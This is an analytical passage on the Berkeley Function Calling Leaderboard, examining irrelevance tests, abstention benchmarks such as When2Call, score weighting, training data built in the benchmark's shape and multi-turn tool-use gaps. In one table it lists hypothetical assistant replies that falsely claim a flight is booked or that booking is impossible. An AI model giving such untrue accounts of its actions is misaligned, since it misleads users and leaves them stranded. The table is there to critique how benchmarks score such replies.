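The test is still useful for larger models. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, ran the leaderboard's irrelevance test on a range of models. Their top-tier group, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 80.2%, so these models made an unwanted call on about one item in five. Open-source models averaged 62.5%.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on APIGen data scored 97.5% on the curated items, higher than either average. It had learned from examples that resembled the test, while the top-tier models are general assistants whose developers may want them to try an imperfect tool before giving up. Its higher score therefore doesn't mean it has better judgment. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models call irrelevant tools to make up for weak reasoning, but the irrelevance scores alone aren't enough to establish the cause.

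They also studied a kind of overuse that irrelevance items can't detect, where a model calls a tool that fits the task but that it doesn't need. Each model first tried a set of school-level maths problems eight times without tools. Problems it got right at least half the time counted as simple for that model. It then tried them again with the option of running Python code.

On these simple problems, the top-tier models' average accuracy fell from 93.2% without the tool to 86.4% with it, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 98.0% to 86.5%. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers chose the problems, because a model that got lucky on its first attempts would tend to do worse on a second round even without a tool. But this effect is unlikely to explain a drop as large as Gemini's.

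The irrelevance score rewards a model for making no call only when none of the functions fits. The leaderboard's ordinary items penalise a model like GPT-5 nano for doing easy arithmetic itself instead of calling a function.

### When the arguments fit the wrong function

A model can sometimes reject an irrelevant function without understanding what it does. If a user asks about the weather and the only function takes an account number and an amount, nothing in the request fits those parameters. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* that earlier tests, including the leaderboard's, made the task too easy in this way because they typically paired requests with functions at random.

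In their main example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only function is:

```python
check_nintendo_switch_game_on_sale(game_title, region)
```

The function checks the wrong shop, but the request supplies a title and a region, so a model can fill in both parameters. Liu and colleagues call this structural alignment, meaning that each value in the request matches one parameter and no value or parameter is left over. The toy item from *Hammer* is also structurally aligned, since 1 and 2 fit `a` and `b`.

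To test its effect, they wrote 101 templates for functions that rival services might share, such as checking whether a game is on sale. They paired requests meant for one service with the function for another, which gave 5,050 items where any call would be wrong. They tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

| Items | Share with a wrong call |
|---|---|
| Requests paired with random functions | 0.00% to 0.16% |
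| Requests whose values fit the function | 10.5% to 41.9% |
| The same, with more matching parameters | up to 90.4% |

The shared subject of a PlayStation request and a Nintendo function could also explain the jump. To test this, Liu and colleagues changed one of the function's parameters and left the request alone. If `include_dlc` replaces `region`, for example, no parameter can take the word "Canadian", and the request gives no value for the new parameter. The function is no more or less useful to a PlayStation owner than before, but across the items, this kind of change cut wrong calls by 58% for Qwen3-8B and by 83% for Watt-Tool-8B. The fit between values and parameters must therefore have caused many of the wrong calls.

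They also looked inside the models and found two competing processes, one that checks a function's purpose and one that matches values to parameters. Strengthening the first relative to the second removed about 80% of the errors without harming ordinary function calling.

The experiment has limits. It counted a call whenever the model's most likely first token was the one that opens a call, without waiting for the complete output. The models were small, and the main results for the three Qwen models come from runs with their "thinking" mode off.

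The criticism only partly fits the leaderboard. If its 240 items were all random pairings, models like these should fail almost none of them. The ToolACE-trained model in Greenstein and colleagues' test failed 11, or 4.6%, which is nearly 30 times the highest rate that Liu and colleagues found for random pairs. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the Texas item also shows that some of the leaderboard's functions resembled the request. The leaderboard did not score such items separately, so a model could fail most of them and still get a high score if there were enough easy mismatches.

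A wrong call can also do the most harm when the match is close. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a refund when the model has only a function for transferring money. Both tasks involve an account and an amount, and a wrong call could send the money to someone else.

### Different ways of not calling

The other main criticism concerns what the model does instead of making a call. Greenstein and colleagues use "Book a flight leaving Paris tomorrow" as an example of a request with missing information. If the booking function requires a destination, the request omits it.

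| Response | Useful to the user? | Verdict under the irrelevance rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Where would you like to go?" | yes | pass |
| "I'm unable to book flights." | no, and it is untrue | pass |
| "Your flight is booked." | no, and it could leave the user stranded | pass |
| A call with an invented destination | no | fail |

The rule treats the first three responses as equal. Ross and colleagues built the When2Call benchmark to tell such responses apart. It gives the model four possible answers: a function call, a follow-up question, a statement that it can't help, and a direct answer.

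Mixtral 8x22B, a language model, wrote two variations on each simple or multiple item in the leaderboard's user-contributed data that a model couldn't answer from its own knowledge. For one, it removed a required detail from the request, so that the model under test should ask for it. For the other, it wrote a related question that the function couldn't answer. For example, an assistant might have access to a school's student records but not the grades the user wants.

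The finished test has 3,652 questions. A call is right for 1,295 of them, a follow-up question for 1,062, and a statement that the model can't help for 1,295. A direct answer is never right, because the model would have to make it up. The testing program calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable one as the model's choice, so the model doesn't write a response.

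| Model | BFCL irrelevance | When2Call accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| xLAM 7B | 79.8% | 42.7% |
| xLAM 8x22B | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.1% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.5% | 46.1% |

Of the eight publicly available models the researchers tested, xLAM 7B had the highest irrelevance score and the lowest When2Call accuracy. A program that always chose the function call would score 35.5% on When2Call, only 7 points below xLAM 7B. The model could avoid a poor call, but it often couldn't choose the right alternative. Most of the eight tended not to respond that they couldn't help.

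On questions that came with no functions, Llama 3.1 8B still preferred the function call 67% of the time. However, the model was given a ready-made call and might not have written one itself.

When2Call has its own weaknesses. A language model wrote the new questions and the wrong answers, and the tested model chooses among four prepared responses instead of talking to a user. A third of the questions require a call, so overall accuracy doesn't measure abstention alone. Ross and colleagues present When2Call as an addition to the leaderboard, which already checks whether a call is correct.

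### Why the simple test remains useful

The leaderboard's rule needs no list of accepted values. A model can refuse in any words or language and still pass, so the test avoids the "NYC" problem that affects AST checking. The person who writes an item only has to make sure that none of the functions fits the request. Like the AST checker, the rule gives repeatable results without a model judge.

Relevance detection tests for the error that a developer most needs to know about, a model calling a function when it shouldn't. An unwanted call can change a record or spend money before anyone notices, while a poorly worded refusal just leaves the user no better off. A developer choosing a model for an assistant with access to payments could not tell from the original Llama-3.1-8B's 50% on simple items that it made a call on 237 of 240 prompts where it should have made none.

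## User-contributed prompts and the averaging of scores

The Berkeley team curated every request and function in the first release and published them. Publishing them risked contamination, because a developer could train a model on the test items, by accident or on purpose, and the model would then score well by reproducing memorized answers. The requests might also have differed from what people ask an assistant in practice.

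The second release, in August 2024, added items from outside the group. The project's PyPI page lists them as "Enterprise and OSS-contributed Live Data", so the contributors seem to have included companies as well as open-source software (OSS) developers. According to Patil and colleagues, they supplied functions as well as prompts. The functions matter because a real request paired with a tidy function document written for the test would be only partly realistic.

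*Sabiá-3 Technical Report* describes the live items as mirroring everyday tasks. According to Summify's *[Paper Club] Berkeley Function Calling Paper Club!*, a machine-written summary of a talk, the release also added rare use cases and addressed contamination and bias. Such a summary is weak evidence of the group's intentions, though both aims fit the data.

Each item in the live set is a single request, and the set has hardly changed since 2024. The word "live" suggests a steady supply of new items, and *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* describes the set as "dynamic, interactive scenarios", but neither description fits. New prompts could therefore only delay contamination. A model trained in 2026 could have learned from the published live items, which was impossible for models trained before August 2024.

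The live requests are longer and more varied than the curated ones. The curated irrelevance requests average 86 characters and none exceeds 203, according to EvalScope. The live ones average 199 characters, and the longest has 10,805, which is several pages of text.

### What the live set contains

The size of each live category can be inferred from published scores. In the Bielik report, every live parallel score is a multiple of 6.25%, which implies 16 items, and every live parallel-multiple score is a multiple of 1/24, which implies 24. The remaining live scores fit 258 simple items and 1,053 multiple items, and EvalScope also lists 1,053 for the multiple category. These add up to 1,351 items, and the 1,000 curated Python items that need a call bring the total to 2,351, the number of single-turn items that Agarwal and colleagues used to test the AST checker.

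The live multiple category was probably a little smaller at first. Ross and colleagues built When2Call from the live simple and multiple items, and 1,295 of its questions should be answered with a function call. Subtracting the 258 simple items leaves 1,037 multiple ones.

EvalScope lists 884 live irrelevance items. The scores that *Hammer* copied in September 2024 are consistent with any count from 871 to 888, so that category can't have changed much either.

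| Category | Live items in September 2024 | Share of the live set | Share of items checked for a correct call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 258 | 11% | 19% |
| Multiple | 1,037 | 46% | 78% |
| Parallel | 16 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Parallel-multiple | 24 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Irrelevance | about 880 | 39% | |
| Relevance | 41 | 1.8% | |
| Total | about 2,250 | | |

If the group kept the contributions in roughly the proportions in which they arrived, the table also shows how developers were using function calling in 2024. They usually gave the model several functions and needed one call. Requests for several calls at once were rare, so the live set has only 40.

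### Lower scores on live items

The Bielik report compares curated and live scores for nine combinations of model and calling mode. All nine scored lower on live items, by 9 to 22 points in the simple category and 19 to 27 points in the multiple category. Live irrelevance items can also be harder. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, one model passed 65.4% of the curated irrelevance items but only 39.5% of the live ones.

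A model might score lower on user-contributed prompts than on curated ones because of contamination, meaning that it had already seen the curated items. The user-contributed prompts might also be longer and messier, or their stored answers might leave out more of the acceptable values. A tester can't separate these causes from the scores alone, but could check for contamination by writing new items in the style of the curated ones, since a model that had memorised the old items would do worse on the new ones.

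The nine models ranked differently on the live items than on the curated ones. Qwen2.5-3B in native mode had the highest score on the curated simple items, 96.00%, but tied for fifth on the live simple items with 74.03%. Gemma-3-12B ranked first on the live simple items with 84.88%, down from 94.00% on the curated ones.

### Two ways to average

With such unequal categories, the overall score depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines them. It could count every item equally, so that the score is simply the share of items a model gets right. Or it could calculate a score for each category and take the plain average of those. If category *i* has *nᵢ* items and a model's score on it is *sᵢ*, the two rules for *k* categories are:

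- weighting by size: (*n₁s₁* + … + *nₖsₖ*) / (*n₁* + … + *nₖ*)
- weighting categories equally: (*s₁* + … + *sₖ*) / *k*

Weighting by size makes the score steadier, because each item has only a small effect on it. It also keeps the mix of requests that users contributed, which is useful to a developer whose own users ask for similar things. But 78% of the score on the live items that need a correct call would then come from the multiple category, and a model that failed every parallel and parallel-multiple item would lose only 3 points.

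Equal weighting prevents a large category from hiding a failure in a small one. Its weakness is that a few items can decide the result, as these scores calculated from the Bielik report's figures show:

| Model and mode | Simple | Multiple | Parallel | Parallel-multiple | Weighted by size | Weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik v2.5, native | 77.13 | 77.21 | 43.75 | 66.67 | 76.6 | 66.2 |
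| Mistral Nemo, prompted | 77.91 | 74.45 | 87.50 | 66.67 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompted | 84.88 | 70.85 | 87.50 | 62.50 | 73.6 | 76.4 |

Bielik v2.5 ranks first of the nine combinations in the report if the categories are weighted by size and fourth if they are weighted equally. Under equal weighting, it trails Mistral Nemo by about 10 points, all because of the parallel category. Mistral Nemo got 14 of the 16 parallel items right and Bielik got 7, and that difference of seven answers changes the average by almost 11 points.

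A score of 7 out of 16 is weak evidence that Bielik handles live parallel calls poorly, though its team names them as an area for improvement. Each item is worth 6.25 points of the category score. The 95% confidence interval for Bielik's 43.75% runs from about 23% to 67% (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples), so the model could plausibly get anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds of such requests right. On the live multiple items, the margin is only about 2.5 points either way.

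The curated parallel items show an improvement from Bielik v2.3, the previous version in the table, to v2.5 that the live ones do not. Both versions got 7 of the 16 live parallel items right, but on the 200 curated parallel items, v2.3 scored 47.0% and v2.5 scored 87.5%. The two versions ran in different modes, which may account for some of the improvement.

Patel and colleagues took a middle course when they drew their 309 items from version 4 of the leaderboard. They sampled in proportion to category size but set a minimum for small categories, and reported the share of items each model got right. This gives rare kinds of request more influence than weighting by size would, without letting a handful of items supply a quarter of the score. It doesn't add evidence about rare requests, though, because only 16 live parallel items exist.

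### The rule in each release

The first release weighted its overall score by size. The scores of Gorilla-OpenFunctions-v2 in June 2024 show this, with category sizes inferred from the scores where necessary:

| Category | Items | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, AST | 550 | 88.00 | 484 |
| Multiple, AST | 200 | 95.00 | 190 |
| Parallel, AST | 200 | 87.50 | 175 |
| Parallel-multiple, AST | 200 | 87.00 | 174 |
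| Simple, executable | 170 | 94.71 | 161 |
| Multiple, executable | 50 | 94.00 | 47 |
| Parallel, executable | 50 | 70.00 | 35 |
| Parallel-multiple, executable | 40 | 67.50 | 27 |
| Irrelevance | 240 | 61.25 | 147 |
| Total | 1,700 | | 1,440 |

Dividing 1,440 by 1,700 gives 84.71%, the model's overall score on the leaderboard. A plain average of the nine categories would have given 82.77%.

The leaderboard already weighted categories equally in its summary columns. The model's four AST scores average 89.38 and its four executable scores average 81.55, the figures Abdelaziz and colleagues copied that month. Because the small executable categories counted as much as the large one, the executable column's margin of sampling error was about 5 points, compared with 4 points if all 310 items had been weighted equally.

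In the second release, the overall score also weighted categories equally. *Hammer* calls this score a "weighted average", but the figures match a plain average of ten category scores: four AST, four executable, irrelevance and relevance. For the January preview of GPT-4 in prompted mode, the four AST scores add up to 342.01 and the four executable scores to 357.00. With 61.35 for irrelevance and 97.56 for relevance, the average is:

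(342.01 + 357.00 + 61.35 + 97.56) / 10 = 85.79

Some of these scores were themselves averages. GPT-4's parallel score of 91.00 fits an equally weighted average of its curated and live scores, such as 94.5% on the 200 curated items and 87.5% on the 16 live ones. It can't be the percentage correct across all 216 parallel items, because 196 correct answers would give 90.74% and 197 would give 91.20%. The multiple and irrelevance scores also fit an equally weighted average.

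Equal weighting reduced the score of a model that never makes a call and so passes only the irrelevance items. Weighting by size would have given such a model about 39% on the live set alone and about 28% on the curated and live items together. The leaderboard's equal weighting gave it 10 points, the score received by the Hermes model that had a perfect irrelevance score and zeros everywhere else. A model that always made a call, however poor, also received 10 points, from the relevance category.

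### How much one answer counted

The cost of this rule was that items in small categories became very powerful. This table shows how many points a single answer added to the second release's overall score:

| Items | Number | Share of overall score | Points for one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live multiple | 1,037 | 5% | 0.005 |
| Live irrelevance | about 880 | 5% | 0.006 |
| Curated multiple | 200 | 5% | 0.025 |
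| Live parallel-multiple | 24 | 5% | 0.21 |
| Relevance | 41 | 10% | 0.24 |
| Executable parallel-multiple | 40 | 10% | 0.25 |
| Live parallel | 16 | 5% | 0.31 |

A live parallel item counted about 65 times as much as a live multiple item. In September 2024, 0.26 points separated second place from third, so one more correct live parallel answer would have moved the third-placed model into second.

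The relevance items had a similar effect near the top of the leaderboard. The January preview of GPT-4 passed 40 of the 41, and the June 2023 version passed 34. The six-prompt difference was worth 1.46 points, more than the 1.05 points between first and third place. The order of the leading models therefore depended partly on a test that did not check whether their calls were correct.

A table of scores could show this uncertainty by printing the number of items beside each category and a margin of error beside the overall score. Adding live parallel items would help more. With 200 of them, the margin for a score like Bielik's would shrink from about ±22 points to about ±7.

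### Weights in later versions

Version 4 gives most of the weight to newer tests. According to EvalScope, agentic tasks (web search and memory) make up 40% of the overall score and multi-turn tasks 30%. Live calls, curated calls and irrelevance (now listed as "hallucination") make up 10% each, and the relevance items no longer count. The weight of live calls has halved from 20% in the second release, while that of single-turn tests as a whole has fallen from 100% to 30%. *Apertus 1.5* covers only the single-turn categories, so it warns readers against comparing its results with the leaderboard's published entries.

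## What the categories counted as competence

The leaderboard averages the category scores into one number, which treats the categories as parts of a single ability. The items and pass rules imply that a model is competent if, given a complete request and a short list of documented functions, it writes the right set of independent calls, or correctly makes no call, in one output.

The request is complete because it contains every value the call needs or lets the model supply it from general knowledge, as with the coordinates of Ottawa. The function list is short, with two to four functions for each item in the "multiple" category. The calls are independent because none needs another's result. *You Live More Than Once* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for AI agents, includes call order among the abilities the benchmark covers. That fits only the later multi-turn tests, since the early checker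 accepted parallel calls in any order.

### What the definition leaves out

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a dentist's appointment to next week. Doing this well takes several skills that the early leaderboard did not test:

| Step | Skill | Treatment on the early leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the appointment and use its number in the next call | using one call's result in another | no item required it |
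| Ask which day suits the user | asking for a missing value | a question failed an ordinary item and passed an irrelevance item, whatever it asked |
| Try another time if the first is taken | recovering from an error | the item ended after one output |
| Keep the old appointment until the new one is certain | managing side effects | the grading ignored what a call would change |

The last of these remains a problem in the multi-turn version, where calls do change a simulated service. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports that the checker examines only the service's final state, so unnecessary calls are not penalised. In 322 of the 734 reference turns in the basic multi-turn category, or 44%, the model is expected to do something destructive without first asking the user. A model that asks before deleting a file or making a payment fails the turn, because the scripted user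 never answers. The multi-turn version therefore penalises a kind of caution that the early leaderboard did not score.

Kovalenko and Redchych also tried adding information about side effects to the function documents. They ran each of the benchmark's 128 functions and compared the simulated service before and after, then had two people and two language models judge which changes were destructive. Adding the resulting hints made no measurable difference to any of the eight models they tested.

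### Training data in the benchmark's shapes

Developers can also model their training data on a published test. Salesforce's *APIGen* followed the leaderboard closely, generating examples in its four call categories. The researchers collected 3,673 working functions: 3,539 web services from ToolBench and 134 Python functions, which they included because of the leaderboard's executable categories. They gave a language model some of the function documents and a few sample requests, and it wrote new requests with matching calls.

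Each new example had to pass three checks:

1. A program checked the format and rejected calls to functions or parameters that didn't exist.
2. The program ran the calls and rejected any that caused an error.
3. Another language model read the request, the calls and their results, and judged whether the calls did what the user wanted.

The third check covers the main weakness of the second, which is that a call can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. Examples written by DeepSeek-V2-Chat passed all three checks in 84% of 40,000 attempts, while those written by DeepSeek-Coder-33B passed in 34%. Salesforce released about 60,000 examples from the two best generators. Three people inspected 600 of these and found minor problems in 28.

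The researchers also made 8,000 examples because the leaderboard tested relevance detection. For some, they removed a function that the request needed, so a question about the weather might come with only a house-price function. For others, they removed a parameter, so a question about the weather in Palo Alto on 25 December might come with only `get_weather(city)`, which takes no date. The second kind is harder because the function suits the topic, and the model has to detect that the function can't fully answer the request. In both kinds, the right output was an empty list or a short explanation.

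Salesforce used the data to train two models, xLAM-7B and xLAM-1B. The table shows their AST scores on 15 June 2024. The first row is for DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which Salesforce trained further to make xLAM-7B.

| Model | Simple | Multiple | Parallel | Parallel-multiple | Irrelevance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, before training | 39.27 | 49.00 | 37.00 | 28.50 | 57.08 | 40.41 |
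| xLAM-7B | 80.55 | 96.00 | 90.00 | 87.50 | 80.42 | 85.65 |
| xLAM-1B | 75.09 | 80.50 | 76.50 | 63.00 | 72.08 | 74.41 |

Training more than doubled the larger model's overall score and put it sixth on the leaderboard, ahead of several versions of GPT-4. The base model ran in prompted mode and the trained models in native mode, so part of the gain may come from learning an output format that the checker could parse.

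*APIGen* also reports that xLAM-1B beat GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 63.88. With the first release's category sizes, that lead comes to 179 answers out of 1,700. Of those, 168 were on irrelevance items, where the correct response is to make no call and GPT-3.5-Turbo passed only 5 of 240. On the 1,460 items that needed a call, xLAM-1B was barely better, with 1,092 right to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 1,081.

### Whether the gains carry over

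A high score after this kind of training could reflect a general skill at function calling or a good fit to one test. *Hammer* compares three specialised models on the leaderboard's second release and on four other benchmarks, which use different functions:

| Model | BFCL | API-Bank | Seal-Tools | Tool-Alpaca | Nexus Raven | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-7B | 79.41 | 72.45 | 76.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 69.1 |
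| Gorilla-OpenFunctions-v2 | 79.10 | 62.5 | 91.1 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 70.5 |
| Granite-20B-FunctionCalling | 76.63 | 68.5 | 92.7 | 58.0 | 75.1 | 74.2 |

xLAM-7B had the best score on three of the five benchmarks and the lowest average, because it did much worse than the others on Seal-Tools and Nexus Raven. A developer who chose between these models by their BFCL scores would have put Granite last, although it had the best average.

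The training still taught xLAM-7B skills that apply beyond BFCL. *Hammer* also reports that xLAM-7B averaged 67.65 on the other tests, compared with 45.67 for the original DeepSeek-Coder-7B. These tests all involve writing calls from function documents, so they can show that a skill extends to new functions but provide little evidence about longer tasks.

Popescu and colleagues provide a harder test because they ran the same models on the leaderboard's items and on NESTful, which has dependent calls. The table shows each base model's scores before and after they trained it on Hermes. Ouro is a family of looped models.

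| Model | BFCL before | BFCL after | NESTful before | NESTful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B | 47.9 | 86.4 | 19.0 | 37.1 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 55.4 | 79.3 | 11.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.6 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |

After training, the Ouro models scored higher on both the leaderboard's items and NESTful. After the same training, Llama-3.2-3B scored 78.4% on the leaderboard's items, but its NESTful score fell from 14.6% to 9.5%. A model with a high single-turn score after training may therefore have improved or worsened on NESTful.

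The choice of training data can affect abilities that single-turn scores don't measure. *TIER* (2026), a paper on training models to combine tools, used the same method on three datasets: xLAM's, ToolACE and DepthBench. None of the training included multi-turn dialogues. The resulting models scored within a few points of each other on BFCL's single-turn categories. On the multi-turn tests, the DepthBench model, trained on roughly a tenth of the data, scored 39.1, while the others scored 24.1 and 21.2.

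*TIER* attributes part of this gap to errors in the xLAM data, where it says arguments often failed to match the function documents. This claim is hard to reconcile with *APIGen*'s inspection, which found problems in under 5% of examples, and with its format check, which should have removed calls with invented parameters. *TIER* gives no count of the mismatches, so its explanation is less certain than the scores.

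Specialised training can also damage other abilities. *Pelican-VL 1.0* (2025), a paper on a model for robots, reports that function-calling training made the model better at choosing functions and filling in parameters but left it unable to do much else. The developers later built multi-turn dialogues from the xLAM data and found that a model trained on these could still hold an ordinary conversation.

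### Changing the names

xLAM's results may have been uneven partly because it relied on the names of functions and parameters. *Hammer* gives the example of a parameter called `timeout`. If `timeout` took a whole number of seconds in the training data, a model may keep writing `10` for a new function whose description specifies text such as `"10s"`. A model can also choose a function because the name appeared in its training data, even if the function now does something else.

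To test this, the Hammer team replaced the names in Seal-Tools' function documents with random strings. The descriptions still contained everything a model needed to make the right call. xLAM-1B's score dropped sharply, while the Hammer model's fell much less.

Hammer's team had already trained the model on random names, using a method called function masking. The training program replaced the names, changed the expected call to match, randomised default values and wrote those values into the descriptions.

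The team also trained a DeepSeek-Coder-7B model with its own method, which allows a comparison with xLAM-7B. These scores count a call as correct only if the function and arguments match:

| Benchmark | xLAM-7B | Hammer's method |
|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, first level | 80.69 | 75.18 |
| API-Bank, second level | 64.24 | 60.04 |
| Tool-Alpaca | 58.96 | 62.95 |
| Seal-Tools | 76.87 | 93.20 |
| Nexus Raven | 57.50 | 83.35 |
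| Average | 67.65 | 74.94 |

Hammer has the higher average, but xLAM did better on both levels of API-Bank. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because the Hammer model was also trained on extra no-call examples. A separate experiment isolates it by training Qwen2-1.5B on Seal-Tools with different shares of the examples masked. Heavy masking slowed the model's progress on Seal-Tools but improved its results on API-Bank, as one would expect if masking makes a model less likely to memorise names.

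Random names are artificial, since real functions usually have informative ones. But developers do choose names that a model has never seen, and a test whose names resemble the training data can't measure how well the model handles them.

### Lengthening the list

A company's assistant may have hundreds of functions, far more than an item in the multiple category offers. In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) took 858 of the leaderboard's items and added randomly chosen functions from elsewhere in the benchmark. The lists averaged about 49 functions at the shortest length and 741 at the longest, which filled 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). They also moved the correct function to different places in the list. They kept the leaderboard's prompts and AST checking.

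The table gives each model's best and worst accuracy, in per cent, across all the lengths and positions tested.

| Model | Simple | Live simple | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 → 76 | 82 → 60 | 94 → 78 |
| QwQ-32B | 91 → 45 | 79 → 34 | 92 → 47 |
| ToolACE-8B | 92 → 28 | 72 → 13 | 94 → 25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93 → 22 | 73 → 7 | 95 → 20 |
| Mistral Large | 94 → 0 | 78 → 0 | 94 → 0 |

These five models were within 3 points of each other on simple items at their best, but 76 points apart at their worst. The leaderboard's short function lists did not show this difference, which would matter a great deal to a developer with a large set of functions.

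With the longest lists, models often wrote calls that the parser couldn't read, and Mistral Large became wordy and invented function names, so many of the errors had little to do with choosing between similar functions. Accuracy also depended on where the correct function appeared in the list. At 120,000 tokens, ToolACE-8B's accuracy on simple items ranged from 28% to 71% depending on that position, and it tended to be higher when the function came late.

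Some of the measured decline may come from the test. Kate and colleagues removed duplicate functions by comparing names, so two functions with different names could do the same job. With hundreds of functions from a benchmark that repeats its topics, a model could call an equally good alternative and be marked wrong because the stored answer listed the other function. This could explain some of GPT-4o's errors, but not Mistral Large's score of zero.

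More recent models seem to handle lists of moderate length well. Patel and colleagues expanded the lists for 31 live items to 128 functions, and accuracy with JSON calls fell by only 2.3% on average across their 14 models. The newer models may still struggle with longer lists, because the severe declines in *LongFuncEval* came at roughly 400 functions and above.

A developer can also avoid long lists by selecting likely functions before the language model sees the request. *AgentWeave* (2026) describes a program that does this, and criticises most benchmarks for treating the list as fixed. The leaderboard's short list is reasonably close to what the model receives in such a system. The selection program needs its own test, since the model can't call a function that the program has left out.

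### Rewording the request

Users can phrase the same request in many ways, but each leaderboard item has only one wording. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) reworded requests from a subset of the leaderboard in natural ways and ran strong function-calling models on them. In a second test, they added functions related in meaning to those already in the list, which are harder to rule out than the random additions in *LongFuncEval*. They report critical weaknesses in how benchmarks evaluate calls, as well as room for improvement in real use.

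The AST checker makes the first test hard to interpret. If a tester changes "New York" to "NYC" in the request and the model copies "NYC" into its call, the call can fail even though the model understood the user. A fair test would either reword only the text around such values or add the new values to the accepted answers.

With speech, the system may also lose information from the request. *BFCL Audio* contains about 6,200 tasks with accents, stumbles and background noise. Noise made every system noticeably worse, and even the best dropped by about 10%. In one example, a user asks for a flight to Austin and the assistant books one to Boston. An exact check is appropriate here because "Boston" is a valid city, so the call would run without any sign of a mistake.

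### Making the calls depend on each other

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) tests dependent calls with a program that creates new functions each time it runs. The functions and tasks didn't exist when a model was trained, so it can't have memorised the answers.

Each function has a meaningless name, such as `func_yep`, and returns a three-digit number. The model receives some starting values and must find a target value by calling the functions. At each step it can make one or more calls, and it sees their results before the next step. If a function receives the wrong inputs, it returns a wrong number without an error message, so a mistake can spread unnoticed through later calls.

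| Model | 5 calls needed | 10 calls needed | 20 calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

The extra chances to fail in longer tasks explain only part of the decline. If GPT-5 had the same chance of success at every call, its 72.5% on five calls would imply about 53% on ten and 28% on twenty, but it did much worse. The longer tasks also had deeper chains, where a call depends on a result that itself depends on an earlier result.

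Maekawa and colleagues tested depth separately by fixing the number of calls at ten. GPT-5 succeeded nearly 90% of the time when nine functions fed directly into the last one, but less than 30% of the time at depths of four to eight. The difference must come from how the calls depended on each other.

The early leaderboard was best at finding kinds of errors that did not occur in these runs. None of GPT-5's 6,054 errors involved a nonexistent function or the wrong number of inputs. In 79.6% of them, the model used a value it hadn't yet obtained, and in the rest it used a wrong value. NESTful shows a similar pattern for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.979 out of 1 for naming the right functions but got most of the final results wrong.

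GPT-5's success rate on five-call tasks with distracting functions rose from 62.5% to 81.3% when each function also returned a list of all the values found so far. The list contained no new information, so the model had been failing partly because it lost track of results it already had.

These tasks are harsher than most real ones. In real tasks, a function name like `find_hotel` gives a clue about when to use it, and the service would often reject a bad input. Patel and colleagues found far better results on 52 chained tasks with 2 to 20 calls, where GPT-5 scored 92.3%. But a chain is much easier if the model can work out the intermediate values by itself. Models had to do this in the part of the experiment where they wrote scripts, because the functions only returned their own arguments. Dependent calls seem to be hardest when the model can't guess a result and has to carry it forward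 correctly.

### Single-turn and multi-turn scores

Patil and colleagues, who developed the leaderboard, reached a similar view of what the early categories had missed. They report in a 2025 paper that leading models "excel" at single-turn calls, but that memory, decisions in changing situations and long tasks remain open problems.

Scores for individual models support the distinction. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct got 77.0% of the curated "multiple" items right and averaged 55.25% over the four curated call categories, but scored only 0.5% on the multi-turn tests. A much better small model, EGPO-4B, scored 84.92% on single-turn items and 56.25% on multi-turn ones, according to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025). In *Close the Loop* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B scored 32.0 on multi-turn tests, and a model of the same size trained on generated tool-use data scored 59.0.

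A gap between the two scores doesn't by itself prove that a model lacks some additional skill. *RC-GRPO* (2026) describes 200 multi-turn tasks in which a model works with simulated services, such as a file system or a set of support tickets. If these are the tasks whose 734 turns Kovalenko and Redchych counted, they average about 3.7 turns each. Suppose a model handles each turn correctly 85% of the time and has to get every turn right. It would complete about 55% of the tasks, close to EGPO-4B's score, even if no turn were harder than a single-turn item.

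The same calculation gives Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct about 11%, far above its actual 0.5%, so the multi-turn tests must have been difficult for that model in some other way too. Repeated chances to fail can't explain the *TIER* results either, because those three models had similar single-turn scores but very different multi-turn ones.

The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. On ACEBench, another test of tool use, EGPO-4B scored 80.0% on single-turn tasks and 74.0% on multi-turn ones, a gap of only 6 points. BFCL's 29-point gap therefore comes partly from how its developers built and scored the multi-turn tasks.

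### What narrow categories are good for

A narrow test makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. A failed simple item has only one request, one function and one call to check. In a long task, an early mistake can ruin everything after it, and a tester may have to read the whole exchange to find the mistake.

Patel and colleagues' 2026 comparison of JSON calls and Python scripts shows the benefit of scoring categories separately. Eleven of their 14 models did at least as well with scripts overall. Scripts scored 10.0 points higher than JSON calls on live multiple items but 14.1 points lower on the parallel and parallel-multiple ones. Part of that loss came from the three OpenAI models that wrote faulty line breaks, which did the most damage in scripts with several calls. An overall average would have mixed this fault in with the models' ability to understand requests.

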